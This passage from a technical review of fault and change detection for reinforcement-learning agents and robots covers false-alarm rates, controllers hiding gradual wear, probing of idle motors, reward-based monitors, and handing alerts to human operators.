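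The fault that depends on the agent's action passed only on Acrobot and Breakout. The lander failed because, for at least one policy, the main engine fired on too few or too many steps. In this paper the fault weakens the motion instead of exaggerating it. On Acrobot no detector had an AUROC above 0.65. On Breakout, ACTI had 0.894 and PEDM had 0.600. A version of ACTI that ignores the agent's actions did just as well, with 0.897. This is surprising, because knowing the action should make this fault easier to recognise. Mittag and colleagues suggest that actions add little in general because, if the policy almost always takes the same action in a given state, the action can be inferred from the state.

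### Averaging over twenty steps

ACTI did not need its backward network. A version with only the forward network had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised its alarms 2 steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend that version. Averaging the scores over the latest 20 steps raised the AUROC at the middle severity from 0.929 to 0.969, but increased the average delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. Mittag and colleagues tried windows of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps, and the 5-step window kept most of the gain with a shorter delay.

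They measured this trade-off only on the four common faults, which all start suddenly. On a ramp, averaging should cost less and gain more. The robot joint with slowly rising friction gives an idea of the size of the effect. Its score rises by 0.004 per step, with a scatter of 1, and the alarm threshold is 3. An average of 20 independent scores has a scatter of 1/√20, or about 0.22, so an equally strict threshold for it is 0.67. The average lags the current score by about 10 steps. Its mean therefore reaches the threshold after

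0.67/0.004 + 10 ≈ 177 steps,

while the mean of the single scores takes 750. When friction doubles at once, the average needs 4 steps, instead of the one or two that a single score takes. The extra delay on the sudden fault is similar to the 4 steps that Mittag and colleagues measured.

Real scores are correlated from step to step, so averaging helps less than in this example. The lander's prediction errors, for instance, probably stay high for several steps around touchdown, and a 20-step average does little to smooth out a disturbance of that length. Repeating the comparison of window lengths on the ramps that passed would be simple. If the test reported the delay as well as the AUROC, it would show how much sooner a detector with a longer memory raises the alarm on a gradual fault.

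## Deployed agents under wear and changing conditions

The paired tests of 2026 last at most 1,000 steps, which a robot running at 100 steps per second completes in ten seconds. The robot's joints, however, may wear over months. On that timescale, a detector that did well in a short test can raise far too many false alarms or no alarm at all.

### False alarms over months of operation

A robot that runs continuously at 100 steps per second takes about 60 million steps a week. The table applies some of the earlier alarm rules to such a robot, assuming its scores are independent from step to step.

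| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the 95th percentile of clean scores (Mittag and colleagues) | 0.2 seconds | 3 million |
| Score more than 3 standard deviations above the mean | 7 seconds | 82,000 |
| One false alarm in a hundred clean 200-step episodes (Nasvytis and colleagues) | 3 minutes | 3,000 |
| CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 10 | 23 minutes | 430 |

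The researchers chose these rules to compare detectors, so the totals are not a criticism of their tests. But even a rate of one episode in a hundred would mean calling somebody to the robot every three minutes.

Even with one test per episode, the small chance of a false alarm in each test adds up over many episodes, as it does over the games of a SAIL-ON trial. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit the chance of a false alarm over a chosen number of episodes rather than in each test.

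If the robot's owner accepts one false alarm a month, or one in 259 million steps, the simple detector, which checks each score separately, needs a threshold of about 5.8 instead of 3. Doubled friction only raises the mean score to 4, so even at full size the fault triggers an alarm only when noise adds at least another 1.8. The table compares this detector's delays with those of a CUSUM, again for friction that doubles at once or over 1,000 steps. The CUSUM delays are calculated without noise.

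| Detector | Time between false alarms | Delay, sudden doubling | Delay, doubling over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, threshold 3 | 7 seconds | 1 or 2 steps | 160 steps |
| Single score, threshold 5.8 | One month | 26 steps | 830 steps |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 4.8 | 7 seconds | 2 steps | 170 steps |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 17.5 | One month | 5 steps | 220 steps |

With the stricter threshold, the single-score detector raises its alarm on the ramp when friction has risen by 83 per cent, instead of 16 per cent. The CUSUM raises its alarm only about 50 steps later than before, so an owner who can tolerate few false alarms has a strong reason to use a detector that accumulates evidence.

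That advantage depends on the scores being independent, and they usually aren't. Greenberg and Mannor recorded 10,000 episodes of a trained agent in HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. Its rewards were correlated over hundreds of steps, and their variance kept changing throughout the episode. If a hundred scores in a row rise together by chance, a CUSUM counts them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence, so false alarms occur much more often than the formula predicts.

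Instead of using the formula, Greenberg and Mannor draw whole episodes at random from recordings of the healthy agent and set the threshold from their scores. Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within each one. They report that this controlled the false-alarm rate in their experiments, and that 300 recorded episodes gave reasonable results in HalfCheetah. At a hundred steps per second, 300 episodes of 1,000 steps cover 50 minutes of operation. Resampling them can't reproduce conditions that weren't recorded, such as a cold morning or an unusually heavy load, so a threshold that has to hold for months needs recordings from a wider range of conditions.

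### When the controller compensates for wear

A controller that corrects errors also corrects the effects of wear. Suppose a motor can deliver at most 100 units of torque, and lifting a part takes 40 units for the weight and 20 for friction. If friction doubles, the controller raises the command from 60 to 80 and the part follows the same path as before. Once friction has tripled, the command reaches the motor's limit of 100, and any further wear makes the arm lag or drop the part. A monitor that measures only the path gives no warning until then.

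In 1997, a Comair turboprop descending towards Detroit gradually collected ice, which made it tend to roll left. The autopilot countered the roll until it disconnected, and the aircraft then rolled out of control and crashed, killing all 29 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the growing force on the control wheel and recognised the problem. Ice builds up much faster than a gear wears, but in both cases the controller's effort increases while the result stays normal.

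How well a controller hides wear depends on whether it has a memory. A frozen policy that looks only at the current state gives the same command in the same state, so it can push harder only if the arm is lagging, and the states still contain some trace of the fault. An integral controller adds up past errors, and an adaptive policy adjusts its own settings, so both can keep pushing harder after the lag is gone. Madsen's controller, which adapts to changing friction, is designed to do this. Benchmarks that freeze a memoryless policy therefore leave out the case that is harder for a monitor that measures only states.

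The best response is to monitor the controller's effort as well as its result. If friction rises steadily and doubles in 30 days, the average command rises by about 0.67 units a day and reaches the motor's limit on day 60. If a healthy robot's average command varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 units, an alarm set 6 units above the original average would sound on day 9, leaving 51 days for a repair. The alarm has to use the original average, because a reference that follows the command would rise with it and hide the change. A detector that predicts the next state from the current state and the command also works, because the same command produces less movement as friction rises.

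The motor's limit also restricts what an agent can do after it finds the fault. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, tested a method that estimates how much strength an actuator (a motor or other device that carries out commands) has lost and then scales up its commands. An actuator with a fifth of its strength needs commands five times as large. In a simulated power grid, the generators often could not change their output fast enough to follow the corrected commands. The method's estimate of future performance did not account for this limit.

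### Faults in joints the agent does not use

Nguyen and Huynh mainly study a fault that a passive monitor cannot, in principle, detect. Suppose a robot's wrist motor has weakened so that it multiplies each command by 0.35 instead of 1, but the current task never uses the wrist. Every wrist command is zero, so the output is zero either way, and the faulty robot produces data with the same probabilities as a healthy one.

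Nguyen and Huynh call such a change dormant and prove that no statistic calculated from the agent's ordinary operation can reveal it. In the terms of Liang and colleagues' theory of detection delay, the average evidence per step is zero, so the delay is infinite at any threshold and longer recordings do not help.

The proof requires that the agent never commands the faulty part. Using the wrist slightly gives a little evidence. The evidence grows roughly with the square of the command size, so commands at a hundredth of normal size provide about a ten-thousandth of the usual evidence per step.

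A dormant fault does not affect the anomaly score until the agent needs the part, whether the fault developed suddenly or slowly. If a robot's wrist wears for six months before the robot starts a task that uses it, the score jumps at once to a level that reflects all six months of wear, as it would for a sudden fault. Tests with sudden changes are therefore a good guide to how fast the alarm sounds once the task starts, but by then the robot already needs the wrist.

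The alternative is to probe, that is, to use the part on purpose and measure its response. Nguyen and Huynh's probes are short pulses to one motor, lasting eight steps. Beforehand, a learned model of the healthy robot predicts the state after each step of the pulse, and a second prediction assumes that the motor works at 35 per cent strength. If x is the measured response, x₀ the healthy prediction and h the difference between the faulty and the healthy prediction, the score is

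S = (x − x₀) · h / ‖h‖.

The score measures how far the response departs from healthy behaviour in the direction the fault would cause. The method sorts the score into one of five ranges and updates the probability that each motor is faulty. It then chooses the next probe by weighing how much the probe should reduce the risk to future tasks against the resources it uses. After an alarm, up to two further runs refine the estimate of how much strength the motor has left, and the agent uses that estimate to correct its commands.

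In the main experiment, one motor of a simulated robot drops to 35 per cent strength while the robot is using only a different motor. The agent can probe once every five rounds, which gives it three to seven chances between the fault and the announcement of its next task. The threshold is set to give a false alarm in no more than 5 per cent of healthy runs.

| Robot | Motors that may be faulty | Faults detected, Nguyen and Huynh's method | Faults detected, best other method | Faults detected, random probes |
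|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 88.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 33.5% | 8.5% |
| Walker | 5 | 73.5% | 77.0% | 30.5% |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% | 8.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24.0% | 3.5% |

Detection falls as the number of motors rises, because a few probes cannot cover the Humanoid's 16 candidate motors. In a separate test on four of the robots, detection rose from 20 per cent with two chances to probe to 69 per cent with six. A robot that works for months has time for many more probes, so the low figures reflect the short deadline more than a weakness in probing itself.

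All the faults in these experiments are sudden, but the tests at different fault sizes give some idea of what would happen with wear. Across eleven simplified machines, the method estimated the remaining strength better than its competitors when the loss was at least as severe as the 35 per cent fault used for calibration. It was only average for milder losses, where noise dominates the response.

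Early wear is probably much harder to detect than the calibration fault. If the response changes in proportion to the lost strength, a motor at 95 per cent strength changes it by 0.05/0.65, or about a thirteenth as much. The robot would need about 170 probes to gather as much evidence as one probe gives for the larger fault. That is feasible over months if the predictions of healthy behaviour stay accurate and the robot adds up the results. Nguyen and Huynh recommend calibrating on the mildest fault that matters, which also suits wear.

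### Scheduled probing and its cost

Other researchers schedule probes for agents that keep learning. *DARLING* restarts an ordinary learning algorithm whenever it detects a change. A good learner rarely takes actions that it considers poor, so it could miss changes in their results. In scheduled probing episodes, the method therefore takes random actions and uses the results only to detect changes. For each combination of state, action and step, it tests whether the average reward or the probability of each next state has changed. Random actions are harmless in a simulated maze but could break something on a real robot, where short, bounded pulses are safer.

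After restart number k − 1, the share of episodes used for probing is

α_k = √(kSAH) / (2√T (log T)²),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and T the total number of episodes. This schedule keeps the loss of reward close to the theoretical minimum as T grows. For a task with ten states, four actions and ten steps, and the 50,000 episodes used in the experiments, it gives one probing episode in about 2,600 (with natural logarithms). Without a restart, that is 20 probing episodes in the whole run. Each provides ten samples, so the 400 combinations share 200 samples, far too few to test any of them properly. Probing on this schedule costs almost nothing, but in a run of this length it also detects almost nothing.

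The guarantee in *DARLING* assumes that changes are sudden and far enough apart for the detector to collect enough samples between them, and that random actions reach every state often enough. Nearly all the experiments break these conditions, and the method still earned more reward than its competitors, including under smooth drift. But the experiments measure total reward, so they don't show whether the detector responded to the drift or the learner adapted without the detector's help.

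*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea, called DAL, to bandit problems. DAL periodically tries each of a small set of options once. The set is chosen so that any change in the pay-offs alters the average pay-off of at least one option in it. For example, when pay-offs are a linear function of ten features, ten suitable options are enough, however many there are in total.

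With ten options and a run of 50,000 rounds, the published formula gives a first cycle of forced trials lasting about 166,000 rounds. After the first ten rounds, the learner would not make another forced trial until a restart. In most of their experiments, Gerogiannis and colleagues also apply the detector to the learner's ordinary choices, which they say often detects changes before a forced cycle is complete. DAL's good results in those experiments are therefore weak evidence for forced trials, though the researchers separately report that choosing the trials more cleverly shortens the detection delay.

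Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL more directly on slow change, using pay-offs that follow a random walk. They compared it with WeightUCB, a method that gives recent data more weight, and gave WeightUCB the true amount of variation in each run. With the smallest steps, WeightUCB lost 7.3 times as much reward as DAL in one type of problem and 3.4 times as much in another. With larger steps, WeightUCB outperformed DAL in two of the three types.

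They explain that very slow drift looks almost stationary over a short period, so an ordinary learner does well and restarts only when the changes have added up. They note that their guarantee for sudden changes doesn't cover an arbitrary random walk. The result is less reassuring for a worn machine, because a learner can keep earning reward under slow drift without ever raising an alarm, which doesn't help someone waiting for an alarm to order a spare part.

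### Reward as the signal

Many changes do no harm. For example, a classifier may receive a different mix of easy cases and still get them right, or a robot may move parts of a different colour. Monitors of reward or risk don't flag such changes because they measure performance directly.

Greenberg and Mannor monitor the rewards of a fixed agent and compare them with recordings from when it worked well. Plain averages waste information because rewards in some parts of an episode are much noisier than in others. Their test instead weights the rewards by

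W = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹,

where 1 is a vector of ones and Σ is the matrix of variances and correlations between the steps, estimated from the recordings.

For example, suppose an episode has two independent phases whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and a fault lowers both rewards by ε. The sum of the rewards has a standard deviation of √10 and drops by 2ε, which is 0.63ε standard deviations. With weights of 1 and 1/9, the sum has a standard deviation of 1.05 and drops by 1.11ε, which is 1.05ε standard deviations. The weighted test therefore needs slightly more than a third as many episodes to detect the same fault. The test can also raise an alarm before an episode is over.

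Greenberg and Mannor prove that this test is optimal if rewards are normally distributed and the fault lowers all of them by the same amount. They have a second version for faults that affect only part of an episode. Both versions are designed for a loss of constant size, such as one that follows a sudden change. Because the recordings are a fixed reference, a gradual loss should also become detectable as it grows, though the proof doesn't cover how soon.

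Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor any measure of loss with a known upper limit, such as the share of wrong answers. The user sets a tolerance, for example five percentage points. The method calculates an upper bound on the loss before deployment and a lower bound on the loss since deployment, and warns when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The lower bound holds at all times at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, such as 5 per cent. This guarantee is much stricter than a limit of one false alarm a month.

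For data that drift, the guarantee applies to the average loss since deployment, and this average responds slowly after a long healthy period. Suppose a robot drops 2 per cent of its parts, the tolerance is two percentage points, and wear starts after 26 healthy weeks and adds one point a week. After n weeks of wear, the average has risen by

n² / (2(26 + n)) points.

Even without statistical uncertainty, this average takes more than 12 weeks to exceed the tolerance, and by then the robot drops over 14 per cent of its parts. An average that started with the wear would exceed the tolerance after 4 weeks, when the robot drops 6 per cent. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every time step and warns as soon as any test does. But the user must then give up the lifetime limit on false alarms for a limit on how often they occur.

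The main objection to reward monitors is that they warn only after performance has fallen. In the example of the motor with a 100-unit limit, the arm lifts every part correctly for 60 days, so its reward stays normal. A reward monitor gives no advance warning, while a monitor of the motor command gives 51 days' notice. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) includes a result for sudden changes that is consistent with this objection. The expected detection delay depends inversely on how much the loss has risen, so small rises take longer to detect, and a slow fault starts with a small rise.

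Feedback on performance can also arrive late. A loan officer learns years later whether a borrower repaid, and a robot may not get a report on a part that failed at the customer's. In *Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Shmakov, Rajak and colleagues (2024) propose a substitute for the reward that uses only states and actions. They report that a Bayesian detector using either this substitute or the expected reward detected changes in control tasks better than the tests they compared it with. A substitute removes the wait for feedback, but if it measures performance accurately, it will also stay normal while a controller compensates for wear.

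Reward monitors are still useful because they identify the changes that need an immediate response. A monitor of the motors or of the robot's dynamics is better suited to maintenance, where an early warning can wait until the next scheduled stop. An operator with both can inspect the robot when only the dynamics monitor raises an alarm, and stop it when reward falls.

### Handing over to a person

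An agent that hands control to a person when an alarm sounds may never do so under slow change. The alarm's moving reference may adjust to the wear, a controller may compensate for it, or the task may not use the worn part. The person then has no reason to step in, and may take the lack of alarms as a sign that the machine is healthy.

Even if the probes raise no alarm, Nguyen and Huynh's method still accounts for the remaining uncertainty about each motor. It estimates a lower limit on how well the agent would perform each possible task, and switches to a fallback if the limit is too low. The agent can therefore decline a task that depends on a doubtful motor.

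A simpler answer is to schedule checks that don't depend on an alarm. Every week, for example, the robot could make the same movements with every joint, under the same load and at the same temperature, and compare the results with recordings from when it was new. This would test joints that the current task leaves idle, and the motor commands would show whether the robot is compensating for a fault. The original recordings would also stay fixed as a fault develops. A minute of these movements every day would take 0.07 per cent of the robot's time. False alarms are also easier to control, because a weekly check with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate raises one about every two years.

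The interval between checks must match the speed of wear. Suppose a check reliably detects friction that is 50 per cent above nominal. If friction rises steadily and doubles in 30 days, it reaches that level on day 15, and a weekly check finds it by day 22, well before the motor reaches its limit on day 60. If the joint wears ten times faster, the motor reaches its limit on day 6, possibly before the next check. For fast changes, therefore, scheduled checks can't replace an alarm.

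More checks and more sensitive alarms also mean more requests for help, and people stop responding if most are needless. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Suppose one person looks after twenty robots, each of which raises one false alarm a day and has one real fault a year. Only one alarm in 366 is real. If each takes ten minutes to check, the person spends more than three hours a day on alarms and will probably start dismissing them unread.

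Deferring more often doesn't always make an agent much safer either. Nguyen and Huynh's method ignores the estimated size of a fault unless the probe's result favours a fault. They tested the method with and without this rule on simulated two-legged walkers, using faults of different sizes from the one used for calibration. The agent used its fallback on 15 per cent of tasks without the rule and 64 per cent with it. Its performance fell below the promised minimum at a rate of 29 per cent without the rule and 27 per cent with it, although the method aims for at most 10 per cent. If the fallback were a person, that person would have received about four times as many requests with the rule.

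The threshold is better based on the number of false alarms people can handle than on a rate per episode. With one false alarm per robot per month, the person with twenty robots gets fewer than one a day, and about one alarm in thirteen is real. In the earlier example with independent scores, this limit added about 50 steps, or half a second, to the CUSUM's detection delay on the ramp.
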